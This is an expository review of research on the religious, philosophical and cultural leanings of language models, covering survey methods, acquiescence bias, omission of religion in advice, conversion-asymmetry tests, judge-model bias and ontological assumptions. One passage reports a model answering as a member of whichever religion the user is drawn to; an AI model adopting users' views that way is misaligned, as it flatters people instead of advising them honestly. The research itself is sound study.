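Recent models still commonly refuse to answer survey questions, but the rate varies widely. In Wightman and colleagues' study, Mistral Large declined 0.8 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 declined 20.8 per cent. To compare the models fairly, the researchers left out eight questions that at least one model never answered, most of them about controversial topics or particular institutions. The scores are therefore based on a somewhat less contentious questionnaire.

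### Whether a question measures the same thing in a machine

A comparison between two groups assumes *measurement invariance*, which *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) defines as test items measuring the same thing in each group. In a simple model of a questionnaire, a respondent's answer to item *i* is

*x*ᵢ = τᵢ + λᵢθ + εᵢ

Here θ is the underlying trait, such as religiosity. The *loading* λᵢ is how strongly the answer depends on θ, the *intercept* τᵢ is the expected answer when θ is zero, and εᵢ is noise. If the loadings differ between people and models, the same set of answers reflects different traits. If only the intercepts differ, the answers may reflect the same trait, but a difference in average answers doesn't necessarily mean a difference in religiosity.

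Invariance is uncertain even among people. Wightman and colleagues cite Alemán and Woods's warning that value scores from the World Values Survey lack the invariance needed for comparisons beyond advanced post-industrial democracies. Language models raise a more basic doubt. A Brazilian who says she is "very proud" of her nationality is reporting an attitude to her own country, but a model has no nationality, so its answer must come from something else, perhaps a guess about what the "average human being" in the prompt would say.

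One way to check for this problem is to examine how answers go together. For example, people who want religion to have a bigger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický calculated the correlation between every pair of questions, across respondents for people and across repeated runs for models, and measured how far apart these patterns were. Human populations were between 0.64 and 0.95 from each other, while models were roughly 1.1 to 2.1 from people. The Mistral set-up that came closest to Americans' average answers was still 1.62 from their pattern of correlations, so it could match the averages without combining opinions as Americans do. One possible cause is that each run was a single conversation, so the model produced its later answers from text that included its earlier ones.

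Another check uses pairs of statements with opposite meanings. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, applied it to 56 models. Someone who worries a lot should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". On a scale from 1 to 5, let *F* be the average answer to statements of the first kind and *R* the average for their opposites. Then

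trait = 3 + (*F* − *R*) / 2  and  bias = (*F* + *R*) / 2 − 3

A worrier who answers 5 to the first statement and 1 to the second has a trait score of 5 and no bias. A model that answers 4 to both has a trait score of 3, the midpoint of the scale, and a bias of 1 towards agreeing. If the questionnaire had included only the first statement, the model would have scored 4 and looked anxious.

On a 300-item personality inventory, this kind of bias accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16 per cent between people. Five models gave the same number to every item. The ten commercial models were less biased on average than the others, but Meyer and colleagues still found them more biased than the average person. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites a similar result from Dorner and colleagues,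 in which three models agreed with opposite statements strongly enough to shift scores by up to 1.5 points.

These were tests of personality and attitudes to risk, so the percentages may not carry over to worldviews. But the results strengthen the suspicion that a habit of agreeing raised some of the scores in Li, Li and Wan's study. An assessor studying beliefs about death could check for this habit by asking models to rate both "Some part of a person survives death" and "No part of a person survives death", and distrust the scores of any model that agrees with both.

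### Social groups inside a country

To see what national averages hide, Wightman and colleagues compared their ten models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey, in 29 European countries and Israel. They calculated an alignment score much like Santurkar and colleagues', but for each person separately.

People with more education and more comfortable incomes were closer to the models. The gap between those who felt best off and worst off was 0.039, and the gap between Protestants and Muslims was 0.051. The gap between Sweden, the closest country, and Bulgaria, the furthest, was 0.090, which was larger than the gap between any two groups within a single social category. The differences between countries barely shrank when the researchers reweighted the respondents to give every country a similar social mix, so Sweden is not closer to the models merely because it has more graduates.

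Country alone explained between 7 and 28 per cent of the variation in individuals' scores, depending on the model. Adding 15 social factors raised this to between 28 and 43 per cent, which still left more than half unexplained. Country is therefore informative, but people within a country differ widely. For most models, country explained much less when Wightman and colleagues used only the 21 questions about basic personal values. A finding that a model is closest to Swedes may therefore depend on whether the questions are about broad ideals or current politics.

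A high score may not mean that a model shares anyone's views, because a model can score well by choosing the middle of the scale, which is never very far from anyone's answer. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large had the highest average scores, and both tended to choose the middle.

### Differences that do repeat

Some differences between models persist under these changes. Didenko and colleagues wrote short scenarios with two defensible courses of action, one at each end of an axis of the cultural map, and gave them to 20 models. They varied the role, the topic and, for 11 of the models, the language and temperature. They then tested whether the models kept their order, rather than whether each score stayed the same, using *Kendall's W*, which is 1 when every condition ranks the models identically and 0 when the rankings show no overall agreement.

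Didenko and colleagues report that the models' order persisted even where scores moved by more than 20 per cent of the scale. For instance, three models might choose the secular option in 40, 50 and 60 per cent of scenarios about family, and in 65, 75 and 85 per cent of scenarios about work. The third model is the most secular on both topics, although no single figure describes how secular any of them is.

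*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a finding by Rozado that models' political leans keep the same direction across different questionnaires. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) compares 50 models on 45 questionnaires and identifies one dominant dimension on which they differ. Random noise would tend to weaken such patterns, so something systematic must be producing them.

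A stable order among models need not reflect a worldview. A habit of agreeing would also produce one on questionnaires that do not balance their statements. Asking models to choose between two scenarios avoids that habit, but they may still prefer one option label. The evidence for a broad shared lean is therefore better than the evidence for any model's exact coordinates. Khan and colleagues likewise say their results do not show that evaluations of this kind are "fundamentally invalid".

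### What a claim about a lean should report

Researchers who publish a claim should at least report the model version, date, language, full prompts, temperature and number of replies collected. They should give the range of results across repeats, wordings and option orders, so that a position on a map appears as a region instead of a point. They should also report refusals for each question, and what happened when the model could answer freely or stay neutral. If they compare the model with people, they should specify which people, and whether answers to different questions are related in the same way in both.

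*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* also recommends publishing each question's noise-to-signal ratio and leaving out questions with a ratio above 1 when attributing a culture to a model. This rule would have removed four of the ten questions for the typical model in the paper's sample. It suits claims that one model differs from another, but it could discard good evidence of a lean that all the models share. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their methods in advance, since anyone who tries enough formats can find one that gives the desired result.

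Röttger and colleagues advise researchers to make local claims, limited to the setting they tested. An imaginary example might read: "In June, we asked this model 40 questions about family and religion in English. It chose the more secular answer in 68 per cent of 4,000 replies. The figure ranged from 59 to 75 per cent across ten wordings and both option orders. The model declined to answer another 240 times, mostly on two questions about God. When we let it write freely, it favoured the secular side in 41 per cent of its replies and neither side in 50 per cent."

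## Examining advice for the traditions it favours and leaves out

Users ask language models for advice more often than they ask them to rate the importance of God from 1 to 10, and advice depends on assumptions that the adviser need not state. Suppose a widow asks how to get through the months after her husband's death, and the model replies that grief takes time, that she should eat and sleep properly, and that a counsellor may help. The reply suggests nothing she could do for her husband. A Catholic priest might suggest having a Mass said for his soul, and a Theravada monk might suggest making an offering and sharing the merit with him, because both believe that the living can still help the dead. The model's advice is complete only if the living can't help the dead, even though it doesn't deny an afterlife and the same model might decline to answer a questionnaire item on whether there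 is one.

One such reply is weak evidence, since the model may simply have avoided guessing the widow's religion. So researchers look for patterns across many replies.

### Counting what models leave out

*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) defines *omissive bias* as a model's systematic failure to bring up a relevant perspective. Most bias tests look for something in the answers, such as a stereotype or a slur, so they can't detect a missing perspective. The AllFaith Religious Representation Benchmark checks whether answers mention religion in response to 150 questions that don't ask about it, such as how to practise forgiveness, whether friends may lie to each other, and what happens after we die.

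Most of the questions come from WildChat, a public collection of 837,989 conversations with ChatGPT. A program extracted about 1.2 million possible questions. A Qwen model cut these to roughly 4,500, and GPT-5 then cut those to about 1,100. Both models were told to keep a question only if a good answer would probably be incomplete without religion or spirituality. The researchers picked 205 of the remaining questions by hand and added 138 from Latter-day Saint, Jewish, Protestant and Catholic sources.

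They then asked 27 models each of the final 150 questions once, with no system prompt, and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to check the answers for any reference to religious ideas, practices or leaders. On a scale from 0 to 1, even a passing mention in a list of suggestions scored 1, but the average was only 0.084, or about one answer in twelve. Most models scored close to 0.1, although Grok 4.20 mentioned religion noticeably more often.

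GPT-5 was both one of the 27 models and one of the filters. When instructed to consider whether religion was relevant to a question, it identified many questions where it was. The models may therefore leave religion out more because of what they include by default than because they fail to recognise its relevance.

Every answer leaves something out, so the researchers needed a standard for which omissions matter. They asked 1,125 Americans whether they would expect an answer to refer to religion if the question came up between two ordinary people. Ratings ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes") and averaged about 3 ("maybe"). Across all 343 questions, these expectations correlated only weakly (0.257) with how much the models referred to religion, accounting for about 7 per cent of the variation.

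This correlation is better evidence than the gap on the benchmark, because the researchers kept the 150 questions on which people and models differed most, which made a large gap almost certain. The survey also asked what people would expect from each other, which may not be what they want from a machine. More religious respondents expected more religion, so a survey in Prague or Jakarta would probably have set a different standard, and the same answers would have looked either more biased or less biased.

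Two of the paper's sample answers show how hard the standard is to apply. GPT-5.4 answered a question about the age of the universe with 13.8 billion years and the measurements behind it. Wingate and colleagues fault the answer for leaving out creation narratives, but many scientists, including religious ones, would call it complete. When asked what to do about a year of mistakes, GPT-5.4 suggested talking to "a therapist, counselor, spiritual advisor, or trusted mentor". The paper presents this as having no religious content, although a spiritual adviser is arguably a religious leader. Gemini seems to have applied a stricter rule than the one the researchers describe.

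The paper's main conclusion is that models bring up religion more readily for abstract questions about death, truth and meaning than for practical ones about grief, marriage or addiction. This gap is plausible, but the paper does not establish it. Its results section reports nearly the opposite, with relatively high scores for grief and low ones for meaning and personal ethics. The two passages use different category names, so they may describe different sets of questions. Keeping only the worst mismatches could also have changed the pattern, by removing questions about death on which the models did mention religion. If the conclusion is right, a user who asks about the meaning of life may hear what Christians believe, while a user who asks how to forgive her husband gets only communication techniques. For many believers, religion matters most in the second kind of situation.

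The researchers belong to a consortium whose members include faculty from Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva, all religiously affiliated universities. They say they don't aim to promote any faith, and their scoring favours none, since it counts mentions of any religion. But counting mentions shows little about what an answer assumes. "Some people find comfort in prayer" would earn full marks at the end of an answer that otherwise treats grief as a medical problem. Advice to an angry man that he is prolonging his pain by clinging to it would be close to Buddhist teaching, but it would score zero if it used no religious term.

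### Reversing the question

Counting mentions also can't show whether a model treats religions differently. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested this with messages written as if by a lifelong member of one religion who now felt drawn to another and wanted the model's thoughts. Each of 20 models received a message for all 182 possible moves between 14 affiliations, including atheism and agnosticism, so every move was also tested in reverse. GPT-5.4 rated the 3,640 replies from 1 (strongly discourages the move) to 7 (strongly encourages it).

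A model that urges caution about every conversion is consistent, and so is one that welcomes them all. What the researchers wanted to find was a difference between directions. For a religion *r*, let *J*ᵣ be the average rating when people want to join it and *L*ᵣ the average when they want to leave. The religion's directional preference, and a model's asymmetry over *R* religions, are

preference = *J*ᵣ − *L*ᵣ  and  asymmetry = (1/*R*) Σ |*J*ᵣ − *L*ᵣ|

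A hypothetical model's replies receive a neutral rating of 4 for every move between religions except those involving one religion, X. Replies about joining X receive a 2 and replies about leaving it receive a 6, so X has a preference of −4. Each of the other 13 religions has one 6 among its 13 ratings for joining and one 2 among its 13 ratings for leaving, which gives it a preference of 54/13 − 50/13, or about +0.31. The model's asymmetry is 8/14, or about 0.57. Preferences always add up to zero across religions, because every reply is about joining one and leaving another. A religion can therefore look mildly favoured simply because the model discourages people from joining a different one.

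On average, the 20 models most preferred Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism, and least preferred the Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. Every model favoured Catholicism and disfavoured the Jehovah's Witnesses, but the models were not unanimous about any other tradition. The researchers estimated from odds ratios that models were 67 per cent less likely to encourage joining the Jehovah's Witnesses than joining the Catholic Church. Atheism ranked low even though the models generally supported people moving to it, because they gave more support to people leaving it.

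The models disagreed in ways the averages don't show. Buddhism averaged close to zero because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured it while Grok 4.20, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek Chat v3.1 and Qwen 3.6 Max strongly disfavoured it. Grok 4.20 also favoured atheism and agnosticism, against the general trend, and had by far the highest asymmetry. The three Claude models tended to discourage conversion of any kind, while the others tended to encourage it. The religions involved explained 30 per cent of the variation in ratings, and the model explained 15 per cent. Another 21 per cent came from differences in how models treated particular religions.

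Grok 4.20 responded differently to a Catholic drawn to Buddhism and a Buddhist drawn to Catholicism. It told the Catholic that Catholic contemplative practice had deep resources of its own, and warned that many people who make this move are reacting to boredom or scandal. It told the Buddhist that listening to the feeling was brave and that it might be "what Christians call grace". GPT-5.4 rated the first reply 2 and the second 7. Both replies describe the two religions' doctrines in similar terms, including the Buddhist denial of a permanent self, so the model's knowledge of them doesn't explain the difference. Grok suggested psychological causes for the Catholic's attraction but treated the Buddhist's as a possible call from God.

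High ratings may also come from a model's tendency to adopt whichever religion a user is moving towards. When an agnostic said he felt drawn to the Latter-day Saints, DeepSeek v3.1 answered as though it were a member, writing "we believe in continuing revelation", whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended talking to former members as well as devoted ones. DeepSeek's reply could reflect this tendency or a lean towards the Latter-day Saints. Reversing the question helps to separate these explanations, because a model that always sides with the new religion will support moves in both directions.

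Israelsen and colleagues don't call these asymmetries bias, because religions differ in how open they are to newcomers and how much they demand of members. If a religion doesn't accept converts, a model that discourages someone from joining it is giving accurate advice. GPT-5.4 warned a Protestant that Jehovah's Witnesses may shun members who leave, and a careful friend might say the same. To judge whether such a warning is fair, an assessor would have to check whether the model also warns about other groups that make leaving hard. The ratings measure how discouraging a reply is but not its reasons.

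But real differences between religions can't explain everything. The facts about Buddhism are the same for every model, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro favours it and GPT-5.4 does not, so the two models must weigh those facts differently. The researchers also tried other wordings, such as "I have decided" instead of "I am feeling drawn", with three models and four religions. The ratings changed, but the religions kept roughly the same relative positions.

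### Marking answers by a tradition's own standard

In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model's advice meets the standard of one tradition. The lead researchers work at Gloo, an American technology company that serves churches, and they state their standpoint openly. They base their account of Christianity on the Nicene Creed and avoid questions on which the main churches disagree.

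The benchmark has 807 questions about seven areas of life. About 43 per cent have factual answers and the rest call for judgement. Judge models mark the answers twice, once against a general standard of human flourishing and once in the role of Christian experts. The table gives average scores out of 100 for 20 models.

| Area of life | Points lost | Christian standard | General standard |
|---|---|---|---|
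| Health | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| Character | 10 | 56 | 66 |
| Relationships | 11 | 73 | 84 |
| Finances | 16 | 67 | 83 |
| Meaning | 19 | 55 | 74 |
| Happiness | 21 | 61 | 82 |
| Faith | 31 | 48 | 79 |

Every model scored lower on the Christian standard than on the general one, by an average of 17 points. The ranking also changed. Grok 4 tied for first on the general standard with 85 but scored 63 on the Christian one. A Qwen model from China scored 83 on the general standard and came first on the Christian one with 70.

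The researchers call the models' usual way of answering *procedural secularism*, meaning that the models avoid metaphysical claims, put individual autonomy and well-being first, and rely on the language of therapy or consensus. They conclude that a model that appears to have no worldview really has an "unacknowledged" one.

One sample question that tests this claim comes from a user who has been badly hurt by a close friend and is struggling to forgive. The typical answer describes forgiveness as a tool for the user's own healing, suggests keeping a journal and seeing a therapist, and adds that letting go of resentment often helps the forgiver most. This answer scores lower by the Christian standard because it treats forgiveness as a way of coping instead of an obligation. An answer scores higher if it cites the biblical call to forgive as God forgives and recommends prayer.

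Skytland and colleagues leave other traditions' standards to future work, but we can imagine how followers of those traditions might mark the typical answer. A Theravada Buddhist would probably approve of letting go of resentment, but might object that the answer includes nothing about cultivating goodwill towards the friend or questioning the idea of a lasting self that the friend has injured. A humanist wouldn't mind the absence of the Bible, but might ask why the answer focuses so much on the user's own benefit and leaves out whether the friend is sorry and what the two of them owe each other. Both might well give the Christian answer an even lower mark, since its main reason for forgiving is the example of a God they don't believe in.

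So the same answer would probably also score low on a Buddhist or secular standard, for different reasons. An answer that gives no tradition's reasons will lose marks with every examiner who requires them, which makes a low Christian score weaker evidence of a hidden worldview. The low score shows that Christian reasons are missing, but to show that a rival worldview is present, an assessor has to find something in the answers that some traditions accept and others reject.

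The paper's other sample question comes closer to doing so. Someone with a successful career feels empty and asks how to find a deeper purpose. The typical answer recommends asking what matters to you, reflecting on your core values and experimenting. It mentions serving a larger cause only as one activity that might feel meaningful. A Christian who believes that God gives each person a calling would say that this user is looking in the wrong place. A Buddhist might reply that the search for a true self with core values is part of the problem. A utilitarian, who judges actions by how much good they do, could object on non-religious grounds that the user should start with what other people need. The answer therefore makes a contestable assumption, that people find their purpose by looking inward. The researchers are right about this answer, although "individualist" describes the assumption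 better than "secular".

The size of the fall is harder to interpret, because a stricter standard could also lower scores. The paper calls the Christian standard "stricter" in one place but elsewhere denies that it is a stricter version of the general one. A useful control would be to have pastors answer the same questions and see how many marks they lose. The researchers also did not test whether scores recover when a model is told to answer as a Christian. If scores did recover, the low scores would reflect what models say by default and not an inability to reason within Christianity.

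### The judge model's own leans

All these studies use a *judge model*, a language model that scores other models' answers, because reading thousands of replies by hand would take too long. A judge model is trained in much the same way as the models it scores, so it may share the leanings researchers use it to detect.

Some of a judge's errors cancel out. If GPT-5.4 rated every reply half a point too high, *J*ᵣ and *L*ᵣ would both rise by 0.5 and their difference would stay the same. An error would not cancel if GPT-5.4 classified warm words about Catholicism as ordinary politeness but the same words about Sikhism as encouragement.

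Israelsen and colleagues had six people rate 28 of the replies. GPT-5.4's ratings were within one point of the human consensus 88 per cent of the time, but it rated Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies 0.8 points higher than people did. For example, GPT-5.4 gave a 7 to a Gemini reply that called moving from Hinduism to the Bahá'í Faith a harmonious evolution, while people gave it an average of 5.7. This error would make Gemini look more supportive of conversion than it is, but if it was about the same for every religion, it would have little effect on Gemini's asymmetry.

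Twenty-eight replies are too few to check the judge on each of 14 religions, and the human raters came from the research group. The researchers picked GPT-5.4 as the judge partly because its ratings agreed best with those of five other models, but that comparison can't reveal a bias that all six share. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 20 models whose replies it rated.

The Christian benchmark depends even more on its judge, which has to apply a whole theology rather than rate how encouraging a reply is. Skytland and colleagues repeated part of the scoring with a second judge, and the models kept nearly the same order. But both judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, came from OpenAI, and their agreement can't show that Christians would give the same marks. The researchers plan to involve theologians and pastors in future versions.

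An assessor can test a judge model for this kind of bias by writing one reply, changing only the names of the religions in it, and checking whether the rating changes.

### What an answer takes a thing to be

Advice can also contain assumptions that belong to no named religion. Haghighi, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Ontologies in Design* that discussions of bias should cover ontology as well as values, and they start with the request to imagine a tree. When Nava Haghighi asked ChatGPT for a picture of a tree, it produced a lone trunk with sprawling branches but without the roots she had imagined (Stanford, 2025).

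Drawing a tree with only a trunk and branches makes it look like a separate object standing on the ground, while including the roots makes it look like part of something larger, along with soil, water and other plants. Neither picture is false, so checking facts wouldn't reveal the difference. A questionnaire probably wouldn't either, because a model that draws trees without roots will still answer that trees have them.

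Haghighi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked four chatbots about human beings. The chatbots described a human as a biological individual and offered non-Western views only when the researchers asked for them.

This assumption can change advice about duty. Suppose a woman asks whether to give up her job and move home to care for her father. If she is first of all an individual, she has to weigh his needs against her own plans, and a model might help by listing the disadvantages of each choice. If being his daughter is part of who she is, caring for him was already part of her plans, and the list misdescribes her situation. Neither approach has to mention religion, and either could lead her to go home.

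The study was exploratory. The researchers put each question only once to four chatbots that newer models have since replaced, so their results can't show how stable the pattern was. Missing roots are also ambiguous evidence, because people who draw or photograph trees usually leave out the roots, which are underground. A firmer test would collect many pictures and descriptions from each model in several languages, count how often roots appear, and compare the results with trees drawn by people in different parts of the world.

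## Asking models what exists

A researcher can also ask a model directly whether God exists, whether people have free will or whether the mind is physical. The replies mean little without human answers to compare them with. The PhilPapers Survey provides a comparison with professional philosophers. In late 2020, its organisers asked them for their views on up to 100 such questions.

### What philosophers, the public and models answer

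The organisers invited 7,685 philosophers. Most, 6,112, had regular posts in philosophy departments in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, Britain or the United States. The others worked elsewhere but published in English. The survey was completed by 1,785 people (23 per cent). They could accept a view, lean towards it or write in one of their own. They could also endorse several views at once, so the percentages for a question can add up to more than 100.

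| Question | Percentage who accepted or leaned towards each answer |
|---|---|
| Mind | physicalism 51.9, non-physicalism 32.1, other 15.9 |
| God | atheism 66.9, theism 18.9, other 14.0 |
| Free will | compatibilism 59.2, libertarianism 18.8, no free will 11.2, other 11.4 |
| Time | B-theory 38.2, A-theory 27.2, other 36.2 |
| Personal identity | psychological view 43.7, biological view 19.1, further-fact view 14.9, other 26.6 |

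Compatibilists hold that people can act freely even if earlier causes determine everything they do. Libertarians about free will think that people have it but could not have it in a determined world. A-theorists believe that time really passes and that the present is special, while B-theorists think that events are only earlier or later than one another. On the psychological view, a person continues as long as their memory and character do. On the biological view, a person continues as long as the organism does. On the further-fact view, being the same person is a further fact beyond both.

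According to Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*, David Freeborn, a professor at the university's London campus, gave the survey to various leading models. They often agreed with each other even on questions that divide philosophers, which surprised him because companies market some of these models as ideological opposites. He describes the models as compressing the space of disagreement. For example, if ten models all chose the B-theory of time, each would match the philosophers' most popular answer, but the ten would show none of the disagreement among philosophers, more than 60 per cent of whom did not pick it.

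Freeborn also found that the models differed from philosophers on some topics. For example, the models preferred vegetarianism or veganism to eating meat. Philosophers are almost evenly split on this, with 48 per cent accepting meat-eating and about 45 per cent rejecting it, so the models were not opposing a consensus. He says the models' positions tend to fit those of "Bayesian rationalists", who treat beliefs as probabilities to revise in the light of evidence, and of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. He is wary of calling these positions beliefs, because a model may be playing a role and may change its answer under pressure, but he thinks they show what users are likely to hear.

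Many models are hard to survey about God or free will because they answer that they have no opinions. In an informal trial, someone instead asked five older models how they would answer "if you had opinions", and all five chose physicalism and compatibilism. With this wording, a model has to answer as a speaker who has opinions, but the prompt doesn't specify who that speaker is. The result may be the model's guess at what a typical English-speaking philosopher thinks.

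Philosophers are also a poor guide to what most people believe, since two-thirds of them are atheists. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) compared models with ordinary Americans instead, using the General Social Survey. Before altering three small models from Meta and Google for their main experiments, the researchers recorded how the models answered. On whether there is life after death, the models averaged −0.73 on a scale from −1 to +1, and people averaged +0.61. If "yes" counts as +1 and "no" as −1, about one in seven of the models' answers was "yes", compared with about four in five of people's.

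On belief in God, the models averaged +0.03, which is close to neutral, and people averaged +0.58. This result is less secure because Kim and colleagues also give the models a score of 4.58 on a belief-in-God scale from 1 to 6, which would be about +0.43 if rescaled evenly to run from −1 to +1. The two figures must come from different questions or different scoring.

The same researchers asked models and 500 people to rate, from 0 to 10, how much of a mind various things have. The models' ratings were close to people's for chatbots, technology and natural things other than animals. The models gave animals 4.04, well below the human average of 6.25. They gave themselves 2.35 for having a soul and 1.27 for being a person. Few traditions would grant a soul to something while doubting that it is a person, so it seems more likely that the models were giving low numbers to any question about themselves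 than that they were applying a theory of souls.

### Eight models and 119 positions

Lopez-Sola and colleagues used a much broader questionnaire, built on Koltko-Rivera's scheme, with 42 questions and 119 possible answers, which they call positions. They gave it ten times each to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B. They sent every question separately, so that earlier answers could not influence later ones, and shuffled the options each time. They told the models that this was a philosophical survey and asked them to choose from the options and explain the choice briefly.

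The models gave unanimous answers on 53 of the 119 positions across all ten rounds. They all answered that people are equal and depend on one another, that political and economic systems are unfair, that humanity should live in harmony with nature, that life is worth affirming, and that the highest state of human consciousness goes beyond the individual ego.

The figure of 53 is easy to misread because a position counts as unanimous if every model always chose it or if none ever did. The question about God, for example, has four options: theism, deism, agnosticism and atheism. If half the models always chose agnosticism and the other half always chose atheism, the question would still add two unanimous positions to the total, because no model would have chosen theism or deism.

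The models disagreed most about whether morality has a source beyond human beings, whether the community comes before the individual, whether tradition is a reliable source of knowledge, whether underlying mechanisms are the best way to explain things, and whether prayer, ritual or magic can change the world. The first and last questions depend on whether anything exists beyond the natural world. Models that give similar answers about equality and the environment may therefore differ on questions that a survey of social values leaves out.

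Only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B put the community first, and they are the only two of the eight models from Chinese companies. Choosing two of the eight at random would produce that pair one time in 28. But one such coincidence among 42 questions is not very surprising, and showing that this is a pattern would require testing more Chinese models.

Part of the disagreement is also variation from one round to the next. On an average question, two rounds with the same model produced different choices 13 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for rounds with two different models. Claude Opus 5 made different choices between rounds on only 5 per cent of questions, while DeepSeek V4 Flash did so on 21 per cent, nearly as often as two different models.

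Agreement among the eight models is weaker evidence than agreement among eight independent sources would be. Lopez-Sola and colleagues point out that the models share training text and went through similar post-training, and that developers train some models on the output of others. The researchers therefore report how many models agree and do not treat the eight as a random sample of all models.

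Four of the questions are about ontology or closely related matters: what the universe consists of, whether it has a design, whether it is ultimately one or many, and whether there is a God. None is among the five questions that divided the models most, and the researchers' summary of the shared answers does not mention them. The models did move towards saying that reality has a spiritual dimension when the researchers told them to be philosophers, so they cannot all have said this every time before.

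### Whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive

The same models also took the Primals Inventory, in which people rate 18 statements about the world in general from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Psychologists had already given it to 5,171 adults.

| Scale | A statement from the scale | Human average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | "Most things in the world are good." | 2.88 | 0.91 |
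| Enticing | "In life, there's way more beauty than ugliness." | 3.83 | 0.77 |
| Alive | "The universe needs me for something important." | 3.01 | 1.15 |
| Good | (15 of the 18 statements, from all three scales) | 3.35 | 0.73 |

As a group, the models scored below the human average on all four scales. The gap was largest for Alive and smallest for Enticing, the scale on which every model scored highest. Claude Opus 5 scored close to the human average on Good, Safe and Enticing, while GPT-4.1 nano scored lowest on Good and Safe. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues paraphrased all 18 statements, the models' scores changed by an average of only 0.15.

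The researchers describe the models' worldview as "darker" than people's, although a base model they tested scored closer to people. The four results are less independent than they look, because 13 of the 15 statements used to score Good are also used to score Safe and Enticing. A model could also score below the human average and still rate the world as more good than bad, since the human averages are all above 2.5, the midpoint of the scale. On the longer questionnaire, every model answered that life is worth affirming, but there are no human results to show whether people would have done so more or less often.

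"Dark" is arguably the wrong word for a low score on the Alive scale. A contented humanist who loves her work and her children might disagree (1) that the universe needs her, that events happen in order to help her, that what happens is meant to happen and that everything happens on purpose. She might also agree (4) that events lack a cosmic purpose, which is reverse-scored as 1. Her score would be 1.0, which is 1.75 standard deviations below the human average, because she doesn't think anyone is running the world. The models' low scores may reflect the same naturalist opinion. People also differ more on Alive than on any other scale.

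The human averages in this comparison come from 5,171 adults who chose to take part. Most were English-speaking Americans, and a sample from Japan or Nigeria might have had different averages. It is also unclear what a model does with the instruction to go with what "initially feels true", or whom "me" refers to when a model rates whether the universe needs "me" for something important.

### What the options take for granted

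A multiple-choice question limits respondents to the beliefs its writer listed, which causes problems even within one culture. The worldview survey by Lopez-Sola and colleagues makes the model choose between two accounts of human behaviour: that free will is real for at least some behaviour, or that all behaviour is determined. A compatibilist who is also a determinist accepts both. Compatibilism is the most popular position among the philosophers in the PhilPapers Survey, but the worldview survey has no option for it.

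The question about the universe is whether there is "a spiritual dimension to reality" or nothing exists except everyday matter and energy. In the PhilPapers Survey, 38.4 per cent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards *platonism*, the view that abstract objects such as numbers exist. Only 18.9 per cent were theists, so many of these platonists do not believe in God. A platonist who does not believe in spirits would have to reject both options, because numbers are neither matter nor energy, and they are not spiritual either. An Advaitin would presumably choose the spiritual dimension, but she believes that brahman is all that ultimately exists, not one dimension among others.

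The options about God also fit some beliefs badly. The survey defines deism as the view that the divine being is an impersonal force, but deists have usually believed in a creator who made the world and then left it alone. Theravada scriptures describe many gods who live very long lives, die and are reborn. None of them created the universe. A monk who believes in these gods can't tick atheism, which the survey defines as the view that there is no divine being. He could tick theism, which covers "a personal being or beings", but that would put him in the same category as Catholics, who believe in one God who created everything.

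One statement in the Primals Inventory, that everything happens "for a reason and on purpose", combines two claims. A Catholic who believes in providence might agree with both. Theravada Buddhists hold that events have causes, including past deeds, but not that somebody intends them, so they would accept the first claim and reject the second. A single rating from 0 to 5 can't record that answer.

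The PhilPapers Survey acknowledges a related problem. It left out questions from non-Western traditions because its organisers could not find any that were familiar to enough respondents and also worked as multiple choice. Its question about personal identity, for instance, offers three accounts of what makes someone the same person over time, but not the view that there is no lasting person, though respondents could write that in under "other".

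### "Does the self survive death?"

The question seems to have two possible answers. A "yes" can cover several incompatible beliefs about what survives. The "no" is just as ambiguous, and the reason is easiest to see in symbols. Let *Sx* mean that *x* is the dead person's self and *Dx* that *x* survives death. The symbol ∃*x* means "there is an *x* such that", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". Someone who answers "no" may mean either of these:

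(1) ∃*x* (*Sx* ∧ ¬*Dx*): there was a self, and it did not survive.

(2) ¬∃*x* (*Sx* ∧ *Dx*): no self survived, perhaps because there never was one.

Suppose a researcher asks whether the self survives death and allows only "yes" or "no". A humanist who calls the living person a self can answer "no", because he believes that the self exists until death and then ends. Nagasena, the Buddhist monk who compared rebirth to one lamp lighting another, agrees that no self survives death but denies that the living person has one. If he answers "no", the researcher will group him with the humanist, and if he answers "yes" to avoid that, the researcher will group him with Catholics as a believer in souls. Buddhists have traditionally rejected both the idea that a self lasts forever and the idea that death destroys a self that existed until then.

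In an early Buddhist dialogue, a wanderer named Vacchagotta asks the Buddha where an enlightened person is reborn after death. The Buddha says that "reborn" does not apply. Vacchagotta tries "not reborn", "both" and "neither", and gets the same reply each time. The Buddha then asks him whether a fire that has gone out went north, south, east or west. Vacchagotta says that the question doesn't fit, because the fire used up its fuel.

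Nagarjuna, an Indian Buddhist philosopher of about the second century, applied this four-cornered pattern much more widely. He argued that nothing has a nature independent of its causes, its parts and the concepts people use to pick it out. He rejects all four answers to the question of whether a person will exist in the future: yes, no, both, and neither.

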